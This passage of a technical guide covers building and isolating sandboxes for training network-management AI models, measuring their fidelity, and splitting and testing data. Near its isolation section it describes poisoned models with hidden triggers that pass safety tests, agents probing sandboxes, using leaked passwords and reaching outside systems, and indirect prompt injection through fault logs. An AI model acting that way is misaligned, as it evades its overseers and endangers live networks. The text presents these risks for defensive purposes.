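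ITU doesn't specify the order of the last two operations, compression and evaluation. Compression can change how a model behaves, so it would be sensible to evaluate the compressed version that will run on the live network.

Throughout, a monitoring agent tracks the simulators and can raise an alert when one malfunctions. If a simulator's quality is too low, the manager may switch to a slower, more accurate one. The orchestrator also tracks changes in the live network. When radio signals begin to fade differently with distance, for example, it prompts the manager to update the simulator's settings.

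### The O-RAN Alliance's offline-first rule

3GPP and ITU leave open whether a controller may begin its training on the live network, but the O-RAN Alliance addresses the question. According to *AI/ ML workflow and use case in O-RAN*, a set of third-party notes on the Alliance's specification, the first general principle is that "there will always be offline training (even in reinforcement learning)". The second is that a model needs to be trained and tested before deployment. Vilà, Pérez-Romero and Sallent (2022) thought researchers had paid too little attention to how RL algorithms for radio networks should train, so they based a more detailed framework for RL on the Alliance's workflow. Their framework includes a way to specify the training datasets.

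"Offline" seems to have a broader meaning in the notes than in 3GPP's text. The notes define online training as learning while the model runs in the network, which suggests that trial and error in a simulator counts as offline, whereas 3GPP would call it online. An operator that writes "offline training" into a contract should therefore state which meaning it intends.

The rule prevents the worst case, in which an agent with arbitrary parameters tries its first actions on real users. It allows further learning afterwards but offers less protection during it. The ColO-RAN agent had trained offline first, but its video users lost throughput when it resumed exploring.

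### Pass marks and proof of resemblance

An operator can follow all these steps and still not know whether its model is good enough. 3GPP lets operators state performance requirements for training and testing and set a threshold for automatic loading, but 3GPP's own requirements include no minimum score for any kind of model. Vendors choose the format of the detailed test results, so results from two vendors may be hard to compare. In ITU's design, the orchestrator supplies acceptance criteria when it requests a check of the simulators, but ITU suggests no values for them. Neither body provides a basis for deciding, for instance, whether to accept the extra congestion that Ericsson's cell-sleep controller might cause.

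Leaving pass marks out of the standards is defensible because the relevant measurements differ for each type of model, as 3GPP notes, and networks differ too. A single pass mark would be too strict for some uses and too lax for others, so operators have to set their own.

That defence doesn't cover how closely the sandbox resembles the live network. 3GPP accepts environments that emulate service "to different extents" and doesn't require the extent to be measured. ITU mentions similarity to live networks only as an example of data quality, in a note to one of its six recommended requirements. The required checks on simulators test whether they operate correctly. In one of ITU's examples, a simulator passes because its Wi-Fi module installed successfully, which is all the task needed. A sandbox could pass such a check, conform to Y.3181 and still represent the operator's network badly.

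The ITU provides for a report on whether simulated data are valid and suggests techniques for checking their diversity and quality. It could also have required operators to try the same change in the sandbox and on real equipment and report the difference, even without setting a numerical threshold. Wilhelmi and colleagues had already made such a comparison with their two Wi-Fi networks.

Neither document has legal force of its own. ITU's recommendations are voluntary unless a country writes them into law, and a regulator could likewise adopt 3GPP's specification in a rule or a licence condition. Neither text names a regulator that has done so. India's communications ministry submitted the ITU draft, but that doesn't make it binding in India. A vendor that complies with the 3GPP text may still have legal obligations to check, since ETSI doesn't promise that the text conforms to any law. An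 operator that wants to make emulation compulsory can require it in its purchase contracts and specify the pass mark and the evidence it expects that the emulated network resembles the live one.

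## Building the sandbox and isolating it

The standards leave it to the operator to build a sandbox that resembles its network closely enough for the model in question, and to keep whatever runs there away from the live network. These two jobs conflict to some extent, because the most obvious way to make a sandbox realistic is to connect it to the live network.

### Packet-level simulators

A packet-level simulator calculates what happens to each packet of data as it crosses an imaginary network. In *Programmable and Customized Intelligence for Traffic Steering in 5G Networks*, Lacava, Polese and colleagues present ns-O-RAN, which connects the simulator ns-3 to a real Open RAN controller. The base stations, phones and radio signals are simulated, but the controller and its xApps are real programs that exchange messages with the base stations over the standard interface. An operator could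 therefore later move an xApp to real equipment without rewriting it.

The researchers used more than 40 million data points from ns-O-RAN to train an xApp that chooses which base station serves each phone. They then tested it on a simulated network of eight base stations and up to 126 users.

A simulator like this can show that an xApp keeps moving phones back and forth between cells or overloads a cell, but it will miss bugs in a vendor's base-station software because it doesn't run that software. It also calculates radio signals from general formulas, which may not match how signals travel in the operator's streets.

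### Emulators

An emulator runs the network's actual software and imitates the surroundings. Colosseum, which hosted the ColO-RAN experiments, has 128 servers, each with a software-defined radio. Polese, Bonati and colleagues explain in *Colosseum* (2024) that the base stations and phones run the same open-source software as in experiments over the air, with small changes to the settings. The radios send real signals through cables to a second bank of 128 radios, and programmable chips delay and weaken the signals as the chosen streets or rooms would.

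Those delays and losses come from ray tracing, which calculates the paths radio waves take as they bounce off surfaces. Ray tracing is too slow to run during an experiment, so engineers do it beforehand and Colosseum replays the result millisecond by millisecond. Villa, Tehrani-Moayyed and colleagues copied a single indoor laboratory this way in *Colosseum as a Digital Twin* (2023). The ray tracing took about 14 hours, simplifying the results for the emulator took two and a half hours, and installing them took 19 and a half. After that, the scenario could run on demand.

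The Colosseum wireless emulator can reproduce an area of at most one square kilometre. Its longest signal delay is 5.12 microseconds, in which a radio wave travels about 1.5 kilometres, so a rural cell several kilometres across would not fit.

Data-centre operators also use emulators, but for switches rather than radios. *CrystalNet* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) describes the emulator Microsoft built because small faults, such as buggy device software or a configuration error, can quickly cause large outages. A mathematical model of a switch usually leaves out some of the vendor's features and almost certainly its bugs. An emulator that runs the vendor's own software includes both, though it lacks the switch's hardware and the customers' traffic.

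Cost usually forces engineers to emulate only part of a large network, with a stand-in for the rest. The emulator then does not reproduce any effects of a change that spread beyond the emulated part and return to it. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues at ByteDance studied their company's past incidents and found that a safe boundary is hard to identify. Their emulator, Crescent, instead uses the repetition in data-centre networks, which consist of many near-identical modules. Mobile networks have less repetition, since every site has its own terrain and crowds.

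### Physical test networks

POWDER is a radio test network spread over 14 square kilometres of Salt Lake City, with dozens of radio nodes on rooftops, at ground level and in vehicles. *Driving Innovation in 6G Wireless Technologies* (2024) mentions 5G devices carried on campus shuttle buses. The radios, buildings and interference are real, but researchers have to generate the traffic because the network has few real users.

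In *On the Effects of Modeling on the Sim-to-Real Transfer Gap*, McManus, Cui and colleagues (2024) measured the links between POWDER's rooftops and ran into problems that a simulator would not have produced. Other users had priority in the frequency band and caused so much interference that the team had to repeat experiments over several days. The measurement software also had the antennas assigned wrongly, which the team discovered only when it analysed the data. Such faults slow research, but they also occur in live networks, and it is better to find out in a test network that a controller can't cope with a mislabelled antenna.

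A physical network is also harder to reset than a simulation. *AutoLab* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a Wi-Fi test site where robots move to set positions so that researchers can repeat an experiment. In one run, a robot strayed far from its intended path, and the site's management system had to detect the error and steer the robot back.

With *OpenRAN Gym* (2022), a set of open-source tools, researchers can develop a controller on one platform, Colosseum, and then move the same software to another, POWDER.

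### Digital twins

A digital twin can be a simulator, an emulator or a neural network, as long as live measurements keep it up to date. People use the term loosely. Colosseum's builders, for example, call it a digital twin even though its radio scenarios are fixed in advance. They are working on a version that can change the scenarios in real time.

In *Network Digital Twin for Open RAN*, Mirzaei, Abualhaol and Poitau (2023) compare digital twins with simulators and emulators, and rate twins higher on nearly every count. They credit twins with real-time operation and scalability "by design", and with almost no simplification of the network. All three worked at Dell, and their comparison describes what a twin should be more than what anyone had measured.

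In *oneTwin*, Zhang, Zhao and Liu (2026) built a simulator of a public mobile network around a university campus, calibrated it carefully and checked it against measurements taken while driving. Its predictions of signal strength were wrong by 7.81 decibels on average, a factor of about six in power. The worst error was almost 47 decibels, a factor of about 50,000. One likely cause was incomplete information about what the walls and windows were made of.

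The oneTwin system adjusts its assumptions about building materials to fit incoming measurements and trains a neural network on both measured and simulated data. It updates in 0.98 seconds. Its error was 36 percent lower than that of earlier methods in conditions like those it had trained on, and 57.5 percent lower in unfamiliar ones. But it predicts only signal strength, and a cell-sleep program would also need predictions of how busy each cell becomes.

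| | Packet-level simulator | Emulator | Physical test network | Digital twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | ns-O-RAN | Colosseum, CrystalNet | POWDER, AutoLab | oneTwin |
| Real parts | Controller and xApps | Network software and, in Colosseum, radios | Radios, buildings, interference, devices | Incoming measurements |
| Modelled parts | Base stations, phones, signals, traffic | Traffic, plus the radio channel or the switch hardware | Most users and their traffic | Whatever the twin calculates from the measurements |
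| Speed | Faster than real time for small networks, slower for large ones | Real time, after hours of preparation for a new radio scenario | Real time, plus waiting for equipment and spectrum | Varies; oneTwin updates in under a second |
| Cost | Low: ordinary computers | High with radios, lower with switch software alone | High for each cell | Continuing: data collection and recalibration |
| Faults it can reveal | Bad policies, overload, conflicts between controllers | Software bugs, timing problems, wrong configurations | Hardware faults, real interference, wrong wiring | Problems specific to one site or to current conditions |
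| Faults it can miss | Vendor bugs, unusual terrain | Hardware faults, effects from outside the emulated part | Problems that need thousands of users | Effects of actions that the measurements never covered |

### Choosing a sandbox for the cell-sleep program

The most realistic sandbox is not always the right one. What matters is whether it reproduces the effects through which the model's actions reach users, so the engineers should begin by listing those effects and then test the sandbox on each. For the program that puts capacity cells to sleep, the list might look like this:

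| Effect of putting a cell to sleep | What users may notice | Check in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Its phones move to other cells | A short interruption or a dropped call | Failed handovers are about as common as in live records |
| The coverage cell takes over the load | Slower data at busy times | The sleeping cell's utilization falls to zero and its load appears elsewhere |
| Phones use a different frequency band | A different signal strength and a lower top speed | Signal measurements at the same spots match live ones, with the cell on and off |
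| The cell stops interfering with its neighbours | Better service next door, on the same band | Signal quality in neighbouring cells rises |
| The cell needs time to wake up | Congestion that lasts longer after a jump in demand | The delay equals that of the real equipment |
| The controller receives measurements late | Late decisions | Reports arrive at the live network's interval |

The second check looks trivial, yet the conventional model in Ericsson's experiment would have failed it.

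A packet-level simulator can cover most of this list. Lacava and colleagues built theirs to study handovers, so it already includes the first effect. The wake-up delay and the energy saved have to come from a real radio unit. Users never notice the energy saving, but it is the purpose of the program. Engineers could measure both on one unit with a power meter in a laboratory, then enter the numbers in the simulator.

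An otherwise suitable sandbox may be too slow. An emulator that runs in real time would need more than two years to train Ericsson's hourly agent, as long as a live cell would. Ten copies in parallel would still take 12 weeks. A packet-level simulator could also be too slow if it has to follow every packet in a busy cell for 20,000 hours. An hourly controller should probably train in a coarser simulator that tracks only the load on each cell, and use the packet-level one only for hours in which the trained agent does something risky. An emulator like Colosseum is much better suited to an xApp that acts every second, which doesn't have this problem.

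### Measuring fidelity

Fidelity is how closely the sandbox reproduces the measurements that matter for its intended use. Comparing settings doesn't establish it. *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* (Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues, 2024) gives a made-up example of a good simulation, with 9,950 devices per square kilometre against 10,000 in the real network. Average density doesn't show whether the devices are spread out or packed into one stadium. The example gives no figure for interference, which is much harder to imitate, and describes it only as "closely replicated".

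A better approach is to replay recorded conditions. The engineers should feed the sandbox the traffic and settings of a past week that they did not use to calibrate it, then compare the KPIs it produces with those recorded on the live network. For the cell-sleep program, night records are especially useful because the operator's existing rule already puts cells to sleep then. If the simulated coverage cell becomes as busy at 3 a.m. as the real one did, the sandbox has reproduced the effect of putting cells to sleep and not just a quiet network. The engineers can't run this test for 2 p.m. because the existing rule doesn't put cells to sleep then.

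*A Lightweight, Open-Source Network Digital Twin Blueprint for IoT-Edge Environments* (2026) describes a test procedure that makes it harder to explain away a bad result. Before collecting any data, engineers choose the KPIs, a tolerance for each, and the rules for discarding failed runs. They then run the same scripted test on the real network and its digital twin at the same time, compare the distributions, and report whether each KPI met its tolerance. If they can't test both at once, they can apply the same rules to a replay.

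#### Comparing distributions

Two networks can have the same average delay while one of them occasionally freezes, so the comparison should cover the whole distribution. One common measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance,

D = max over x of |F_live(x) − F_sandbox(x)|

where F(x) is the share of measurements at or below x. D is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. *State Aware Traffic Generation for Real-Time Network Digital Twins* (2025) uses it to compare artificial traffic with real traffic, along with measures of autocorrelation, which is how strongly each value depends on earlier ones. The second kind of measure is necessary because D ignores order. An hour of steady congestion and sixty scattered minutes of it can have the same distribution, but only the first gives the program time to wake a cell.

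D can also be small when the error is serious. If throughput falls below 20 Mbit/s in 4 percent of live hours but only 1 percent of simulated ones, the curves differ by 0.03 at that point, even though the sandbox reproduces only a quarter of the bad hours. The engineers should therefore set a separate tolerance for the worst few percent of measurements.

Correlation has a different weakness, as it can miss constant errors and small delays. When Villa and colleagues compared their laboratory with its copy in Colosseum, the average similarity was up to 0.987 for throughput and 0.982 for signal quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect. One phone's signal quality differed by a steady 5 decibels, a factor of about three, and still scored 0.994. Their formula subtracts each network's average before comparing them, so a constant error does not affect the score. It also takes the best match among several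 time shifts, which hides small delays. The score alone would not have revealed the 5-decibel offset, but the researchers noticed it in their graphs and suggest correcting it by adjusting the signal gains.

#### Two runs as a yardstick

Even a perfect sandbox would not match the live network exactly, because chance plays a part in both. Users arrive at random moments, and a simulator imitates this with random numbers that start from a value called a seed. Two runs with identical settings and different seeds give slightly different results. The gap between them is a natural yardstick:

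R = (difference between sandbox and live network) ÷ (difference between two runs of the sandbox)

Suppose that median throughput differs by 4 percent between two runs. If the sandbox differs from the live network by 5 percent, R, the second difference divided by the first, is 1.25, and there is little left to improve. If the sandbox differs by 20 percent, R is 5, and the difference is probably not due to chance.

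*OpenTwin* (2026), which concerns twins that check a controller's policies before deployment, compares the twin's error with the gap between two runs on networks of 4 to 16 cells. With settings inferred from the network's measurements, the twin's median KPI error was between 14.4 and 34.9 percent. Continuous calibration cut it to between 2.7 and 6.5 percent. The calibrated error was no larger than the gap between two runs at five of the seven network sizes, and within one percentage point of it at the other two. The "physical" network in this test seems to have been simulated too, so a real one may be harder to match.

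The yardstick is easier to meet when the simulator is noisy. If two runs differ by 30 percent, almost any sandbox will pass. Longer runs reduce the noise, and a fixed tolerance alongside R excludes sandboxes that would still pass because of it.

#### Whether the errors matter to the model

A sandbox can also match every recorded KPI with the wrong configuration. In the *OpenTwin* experiments, many different configurations produced the same measurements. Two such configurations might produce the same KPIs while a capacity cell is on but different ones when it is asleep, and the agent's job is to decide whether to put the cell to sleep.

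In a related result on POWDER, McManus and colleagues found that the simulation closest to reality isn't necessarily the best one to train on. They simulated the testbed's rooftop links with three standard formulas for how radio signals weaken, and the Ericsson model fitted the measured signal quality best. They then trained neural networks to predict signal quality, one on real measurements and one on each simulated dataset. The network trained on real data had an average error of 2.0, and the others had errors between 5.0 and 5.6. Training on data from the much simpler free-space formula gave a marginally lower error than training on data from the Ericsson model.

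Some researchers therefore measure fidelity from the agent's point of view. *Toward Trustworthy Digital Twins in AI Agent-based Wireless Network Optimization* (2025) describes a score called the DT-bisimulation metric, which compares the twin with the real network on the rewards an agent would receive and the probabilities of moving from each state to the next. The performance lost at deployment can't exceed a linear sum of this score and the agent's remaining training error. A similarity of 0.98 provides no such limit and implies nothing definite about how a controller will perform.

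The guarantee requires a calculation that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. If engineers sort each of the eleven numbers that Ericsson's agent observed into three levels, there are 177,147 states and, with two actions, about 63 billion steps. A computer can manage that, but not the 2 × 10²² steps required with ten levels each. The method also needs an estimate of how the real network responds to each action, including those that the operator has never tried.

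An easier test is to add a deliberate error to the twin. *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN* (2026) uses one simulator as both the live network and the twin, but gives the twin the wrong transmit power for neighbouring cells, so any disagreement between the two must come from that error. Engineers could do the same with the cell-sleep agent and increase the error until its decisions get worse. If they know the real power to within 1 decibel, that is accurate enough if the decisions get worse only at an error of 10 decibels, but they should measure the power more precisely if half a decibel is enough.

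### Isolating the sandbox

A sandbox protects users only if nothing inside it can act on the live network. ETSI (2025) notes in TR 104 051, its technical report on AI security in telecoms, that new models may need a separate test bed because telecom systems are critical infrastructure. The model may train on live data, but during training and evaluation it has no connection to the systems that would act on its output. An operator could set up this isolation for the cell-sleep program in six steps.

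1. Give the sandbox its own accounts, passwords and keys, none of which work on the live network. Engineers often set up a sandbox by copying configuration files from the live controller, and any password in those files comes along, so the copying process should scan for them.

2. Copy live data in one direction only. The live network writes its measurements to a store, and the sandbox reads a copy. The strictest version uses a data diode, a device that can physically transmit only one way. This resolves most of the conflict between realism and isolation, since a digital twin needs measurements to come in but doesn't need to send commands out. A few minutes' delay costs an hourly controller very little.

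3. Remove every network route from the sandbox to the live control interfaces. The more realistic the sandbox, the more this matters. ns-O-RAN uses a real controller and the standard control interface, so a real base station might well obey a command that an engineer meant for a simulated one and sent to the wrong address.

4. Remove personal data before the copy, not after it. The cell-sleep agent observes only totals for each cell and the time of day, so it needs no records of individuals. A simulator of moving users might seem to need them, but swapping phone numbers for codes is weak protection, because a trail of times and places can identify a person by itself. Artificial users with realistic statistics are safer, although they may lack the rare behaviour that causes trouble.

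5. Check every model and program that comes from outside. The engineers should verify who made it and that nobody has altered it since, then run it first with no network access at all.

6. Keep the pipelines apart. If two vendors' xApps train in the same sandbox, neither should be able to read or change the other's data, and neither should see the data reserved for the final test. Alavirad and colleagues recommend containers, which package each algorithm with the software it depends on. Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, however, so a virtual machine is the better choice for code that the operator doesn't trust.

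The safest way to move a trained model out of the sandbox is to have a separate release system fetch it, so that the sandbox never needs permission to write to the live network. If the operator uses 3GPP's threshold for automatic loading, the sandbox's test report determines which models are loaded onto the live network, so anyone who can falsify the report can deploy a model.

Isolation can also lapse without anyone noticing, for example when an engineer opens a connection to fix a problem and forgets to close it. To catch this, a scheduled job can try to reach each live control address from inside the sandbox and raise an alarm if any attempt succeeds.

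#### What isolation doesn't stop

These barriers stop harmful commands from leaving the sandbox, but an attacker may still be able to add training examples that label a particular kind of malicious activity as harmless. According to ETSI, researchers have trained models on such data that work well in general but consistently ignore that activity. A load-balancing model could similarly learn to overload certain cells whenever a specific trigger appears.

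Sandbox tests are unlikely to catch a poisoned model that misbehaves only when it sees a trigger, because the engineers don't know the trigger and probably won't include it. ETSI warns that attackers can build poisoned models that appear to pass safety tests. It suggests training on deliberately manipulated examples and combining several models, which makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Knowing where the data and the model came from probably helps more than additional testing.

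### When the occupant can run commands

The cell-sleep agent can only switch a cell on or off, so it will not search for holes in its sandbox. ETSI expects language models, by contrast, to write repair plans for network faults, including configuration changes and code, which other systems could apply automatically. To test such an agent properly, engineers have to let it run commands, and when one fails, it may try another that nobody anticipated. In August 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported on a case from the previous month in which supposedly isolated test agents had reached outside systems.

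The six steps still apply, but they now have to withstand an agent that may probe them for weaknesses. For example, an agent may find and use a password left in a configuration file, which a program that can't read files could not do. Internet access should be off by default, and any software the agent needs should be available from an internal copy. Engineers should run each test in a fresh virtual machine and delete it afterwards. They should keep the record of the agent's commands, and the switch that stops the agent, on a machine it can't reach.

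AutoLab, which Chen and colleagues built for human researchers working over the Internet, has a useful design for the agent's tools. A researcher can request that a robot go to a certain place but can't drive its motors. The same program checks each experiment while the researcher writes it and again at the physical site, so altering the file in between doesn't bypass the rules. A language-model agent could likewise submit requests such as "put cell 12 to sleep" to a program outside its sandbox, which would decide whether to carry them out on the test network.

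The text an agent reads is also a risk. A traffic forecaster treats a fault log as data, but a language model may treat a sentence in it as an instruction. ETSI calls this indirect prompt injection and warns that downstream systems could execute what the attacker wrote. One-way copying doesn't prevent this, because the log travels in the permitted direction. Filters catch some of these attacks, but limiting what the agent could do if it obeyed one is more dependable.

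A person or a separate tool should also review the model's output as if it came from an unknown source. ETSI points out that even an unaltered public model can write code with security flaws, and if that code is approved as a repair, the flaws leave the sandbox with it.

These restrictions make the test less like the agent's real work. An agent that normally looks up vendors' manuals online will do worse without them, and its engineers may be tempted to open a connection. Copying the manuals into the sandbox takes longer but keeps it isolated.

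## Training and testing supervised models

Supervised models can learn from existing records, so they are easier than RL agents to prepare away from the live network. The sandbox supplies examples that the records lack, such as rare faults. Most mistakes in this work make a model look better than it is, and a common one occurs when engineers split the data before training.

### Choosing and splitting the data

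The records for a forecaster that serves the cell-sleep program should cover several full weeks at both busy and quiet sites. Engineers should mark every hour in which a cell was asleep, so that the model doesn't treat sleep as a lack of demand. They should also check that each input will exist when the model needs it. *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard* (2026), an audit of a public forecasting benchmark, specifies that everything the model receives before a prediction, including the answers to earlier predictions, must have been available when that prediction was made.

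The engineers divide the examples into a training set, a validation set for choosing the model's settings, and a test set that they use only at the end. Assigning examples to these sets at random is usual in machine learning but wrong for network measurements, because neighbouring hours resemble each other. If each example pairs 48 hours of measurements with the hour that follows, two consecutive examples share 47 of their 48 inputs, and the answer to the earlier one is an input to the later one.

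A small invented example shows the effect. The table gives one cell's utilization, in percent, on four evenings.

| | 5 p.m. | 6 p.m. | 7 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30 | 32 | 31 |
| Tuesday | 44 | 46 | 45 |
| Wednesday | 36 | 38 | 37 |
| Thursday | 46 | 48 | 47 |

Suppose a model has only memorized its training data. It predicts the average of the training hours from the same day or, if there are none from that day, the average of all training hours. A random split might put Monday 6 p.m., Tuesday 5 p.m., Wednesday 7 p.m. and Thursday 6 p.m. in the test set, and the average error would be 1.1 points. If the engineers train the model on Monday to Wednesday and test it on Thursday, the error is 9.3 points. The larger error is the realistic one because, in service, the model always has to forecast a day that is not in its training data.

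*The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (Sharma, Saini and Behl, 2026) measured the same effect on real traffic. The paper's model identifies the type of service an encrypted connection carries, such as a video call or an online game. On recordings from a commercial 5G network, it scored 0.992 out of 1 when the researchers split the connections at random. When they put each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, the same model scored 0.567. When they trained it on the earliest connections and tested it on the latest, it scored about 0.4. Each recording contained a single app, so with the random split, the model could identify the service by recognizing the recording. Part of the drop occurred because some apps had only one or two recordings, so keeping recordings whole sometimes removed an app from training altogether.

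The right split depends on how the data were collected. On a month of traffic from a national research network, Sharma and colleagues found that splitting by day, by time or by client made no difference, but testing on unfamiliar servers cut the score from 0.78 to 0.59. They suggest training a simple decision tree on one identifier alone to see how well it does, which takes seconds. On the 5G data, a tree trained on the recording's identifier scored 0.983 under the random split and exactly 0 when no recording was divided between the training and test sets. For a traffic forecaster, the identifiers to try would be the site number and the date.

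A forecaster for a whole network has to work on later dates and at sites outside its training data, so the test set should differ in both. Larumbe-Lizarraga, Pereira and Vaca-Rubio (2026) split their data this way in *Goal-oriented probabilistic forecasting for dynamic PRB allocation in 5G networks*. Their data were hourly measurements from 2,880 beams of real 5G base stations, where each cell divides its coverage among 32 beams. They trained six models, most of them on 150 beams from weeks 1 to 5, and tested on 450 other beams in week 6 and again in week 11.

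The models' average errors rose by 30 to 131 percent between the two tests. A transformer had the lowest error in week 6, but two other models had lower errors than it did in week 11. Week 11 could have been unusual, but an operator who tested only on the week after training would have picked the transformer without knowing how quickly its error would grow.

### Adding simulated data

Simulated data can cover cases missing from the records, such as a site that doesn't exist yet. *Digital Network Twins for Next-Generation Wireless* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) proposes generating most of the data with a ray tracer and correcting it with a small number of real measurements. The measurements help set how often each scenario appears and tune the simulated radio channel.

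Another approach is to train first on an operator's records and then on data from a test network. In *RAN-JEPA*, Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a model that predicts the effects of cell sleep. They first trained it on 84 days of ordinary records from 264 of an operator's base stations, which contained no marked sleep decisions. They then used 180 days of ordinary measurements from a four-cell test network, and finally 90 days of experiments there in which they put cells to sleep and woke them. No experimental scenario appeared in both training and testing.

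The final test of a forecaster's accuracy should use only real measurements, whatever the training set contains. Engineers can train one version on real data, one on simulated data and one on both, then compare all three on the same real test set. If the version trained on both is no more accurate than the one trained on real data alone, they should leave the simulated data out.

Mixing sources can also lead a model to learn differences between the sources instead of differences between the classes. Sharma and colleagues merged two datasets and found that the transport protocol field was 0 in 11,985 rows, 99.9 percent of which belonged to one class. The field was 0 only because one preprocessing script had failed to read it. A fault detector could have a similar problem if all its normal examples came from the live network and all its faults from a simulator. It could score perfectly in testing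 by recognizing simulated data, then miss every real fault. Both sources therefore need to supply both normal and fault examples.

A simulator's simplifications can decide which model looks best. *Is Forecasting Accuracy Enough?* (Demirci, Mantelet and colleagues, 2026) compared seven forecasting models for satellite traffic. On artificial traffic, the top three were always the ones built on the same statistical theory as the traffic generator, and a small neural network called DLinear came last or second to last. On a real trace of campus Wi-Fi, DLinear came first and two of the former top three came last. The artificial traffic had no daily or weekly cycle, and when the researchers removed these cycles from the real trace, one of the original top three led again.

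### Why a 99 percent accurate detector raises mostly false alarms

Suppose a fault detector checks 1,000 cells every hour, and one check in 1,000 coincides with a fault. It catches 99 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the healthy checks, so it is right 99 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent for a detector that never raises an alarm. Of 24,000 checks a day, 24 involve a fault, and the first detector catches nearly all of them. It also raises about 240 false alarms, so only 9 percent of its alarms are real.

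The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

precision = ps ÷ [ps + (1 − p)f]

where p is the share of checks with a fault, s the share of faults that the detector catches and f the share of healthy checks in which it raises an alarm. The same detector looks very different as p changes:

| Share of checks with a fault | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 99% |
| 1% | 50% |
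| 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.01% | 1% |

A sandbox test set often resembles the top row, because engineers create many faults to have something to test. They should recalculate the precision using the live network's fault rate and report the result as false alarms per day, so the people who answer the alarms know what to expect.

### Creating rare faults

*FALCON* (2025) describes how to produce faults in an Open RAN test network. A program draws a random duration between 30 and 90 minutes and picks a type of fault, such as an overloaded processor or a shortage of memory. Each software component then has a 40 percent chance of being disturbed, with the severity also chosen at random. The researchers also dropped packets to imitate failing links. They collected 65,765 samples from normal and disturbed operation. *Automated Fault Detection in 5G Core Networks Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes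 similar work on the core network using Chaos Mesh, an open-source tool that can produce faults such as slow or unavailable storage.

Random timing is an important part of such a procedure. *Beyond Measurement Metrics* (2026) lists things a traffic classifier can learn by accident, including the order in which researchers collected the data, the state of the operating system and the background traffic. If engineers run all the normal tests in the morning and all the faults in the afternoon, a detector can learn to distinguish them by time of day.

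Artificial faults have to look like real ones. *TelecomTS* (2025), a dataset of network measurements, bases its artificial anomalies on behaviour that telecom researchers have reported, because random drops in a measurement don't resemble real faults. One of its real anomalies is a lasting shift in the trend, which a detector trained on brief dips could miss.

Normal examples need to be chosen as carefully as faulty ones. *Explainable Anomaly Detection in 5G Networks through Continuous Time Graphs* (2026) uses seven staged attacks on a 5G network, each matched with comparable normal traffic. Without this matching, a detector might learn only to tell one protocol from another. For a harder test, engineers could leave one type of fault out of training and check whether the model still detects it.

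### A worked test: choosing beams for cars

Alavirad and colleagues run a series of tests on one supervised model. The O-RAN Alliance's research group published their report, but the views are the authors' own. The model chooses radio beams for cars on a city street. A roadside transmitter and each car have 16 antenna elements each, which allows up to 256 beam pairs, and the model picks one of 61 pairs. Its input is a simplified image of the street, with one value for the receiving car, another for other vehicles and zero for the road. The data came from a traffic simulator and a ray tracer.

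The researchers found two faults in the data before they looked at the model. One pair of beams was the right answer in more than half the samples, so a program could get most of them right by always choosing that pair. They recommend using fewer examples of the common pair and collecting more of the others. The receiving cars also lay mostly along one diagonal of the image, although the model was supposed to work for cars anywhere in it. The test set had the same uneven coverage, so a good test score would not have revealed the problem.

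The model's accuracy kept rising on the training set but stayed flat on the validation set. This is called overfitting, and it happened because the model was memorizing examples instead of learning a rule that applies to new ones. Alavirad and colleagues suggest using a simpler model or penalizing large weights.

They then ran an adversarial test, adding noise calculated to mislead the model. Accuracy dropped considerably, and the model confused one beam pair with another almost 400 times. It is hard to tell how much this matters on a live network. If the noise gave pixels in-between values, the altered images don't correspond to any arrangement of vehicles. Shifting a few cars or deleting one would be a more realistic test.

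An attribution analysis estimates how much each part of the input contributed to an answer. For the sample that the researchers show, the influential pixels were mostly on the diagonal, where the training cars had been. Finally, they flipped the images to put cars in the empty corners. They had no correct answers for the flipped images, so they measured the model's uncertainty through the entropy of its predictions,

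H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to beam pair i. H is zero when the model is certain and highest when it rates all pairs equally. The distribution of H changed after the flip. A change in certainty doesn't prove that the answers were wrong, but the measure needs no correct answers, so engineers could also use it on live data.

The simplest test, a plot of where the cars were, was the most useful because it revealed the gap before any training. The attribution and flipping tests mainly confirmed it. The researchers did not retrain the model on better data, so the example shows how to diagnose such faults but not how well the remedies work.

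### Retraining

When traffic patterns change, engineers retrain the model. They should test the current model on each new example before training on it. The model makes a forecast, and the engineers record its error once the true value arrives, then add the example to the training data. *TS-Arena* (2025), a public platform for comparing forecasting models, applies a stricter rule and accepts only forecasts submitted before the true values exist. New data may also contain faulty or poisoned measurements, so engineers should screen it before training.

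#### Answers that arrive late

The actual values for a 24-hour forecast made at noon on Monday are not all known until noon on Tuesday. Some research code updates the model an hour after the forecast with all 24 hourly values, even though 23 of them would not exist yet. Fentazi, Ameur and Ksentini (2026) found in *Training on the Future* that this error inflated the apparent gains of simple correction methods by up to 110 percent.

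They also enforced the proper delay in four published methods that adjust a forecaster while it is in use, then tested them on five standard datasets, none from a mobile network. On one dataset, all four methods improved on the frozen model. On the other four, the largest statistically significant improvement was half a percent, and at least one method did significantly worse than no adjustment. An operator should therefore always include the frozen model when comparing such methods.

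#### Deciding when to retrain

Answers for a fault detector can take longer still, because someone has to investigate each alarm. Engineers can meanwhile watch for drift in the model's inputs. A mobile operator's model described in *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) runs every month without retraining, and its engineers track each input with the population stability index,

PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

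The population stability index divides the training data into ten equal groups by value and compares each group's share with the share of new data in the same range. If the group with the highest values grew to a fifth of the new data and the other groups shrank evenly, the index would rise from 0 to 0.08. Inputs can change without making the forecasts worse, and *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) cautions that a detected change doesn't mean retraining will help.

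*Prepared for the Unknown* (Poenaru-Olaru, van 't Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested drift-triggered retraining on operational data from ING, a Dutch bank. The data were nine months of processor and memory measurements from eight servers, 16 series in all, and the models forecast each series two weeks ahead. One set of models was retrained every month, and the other only when a detector found that the most recent two weeks differed from an eight-week reference period.

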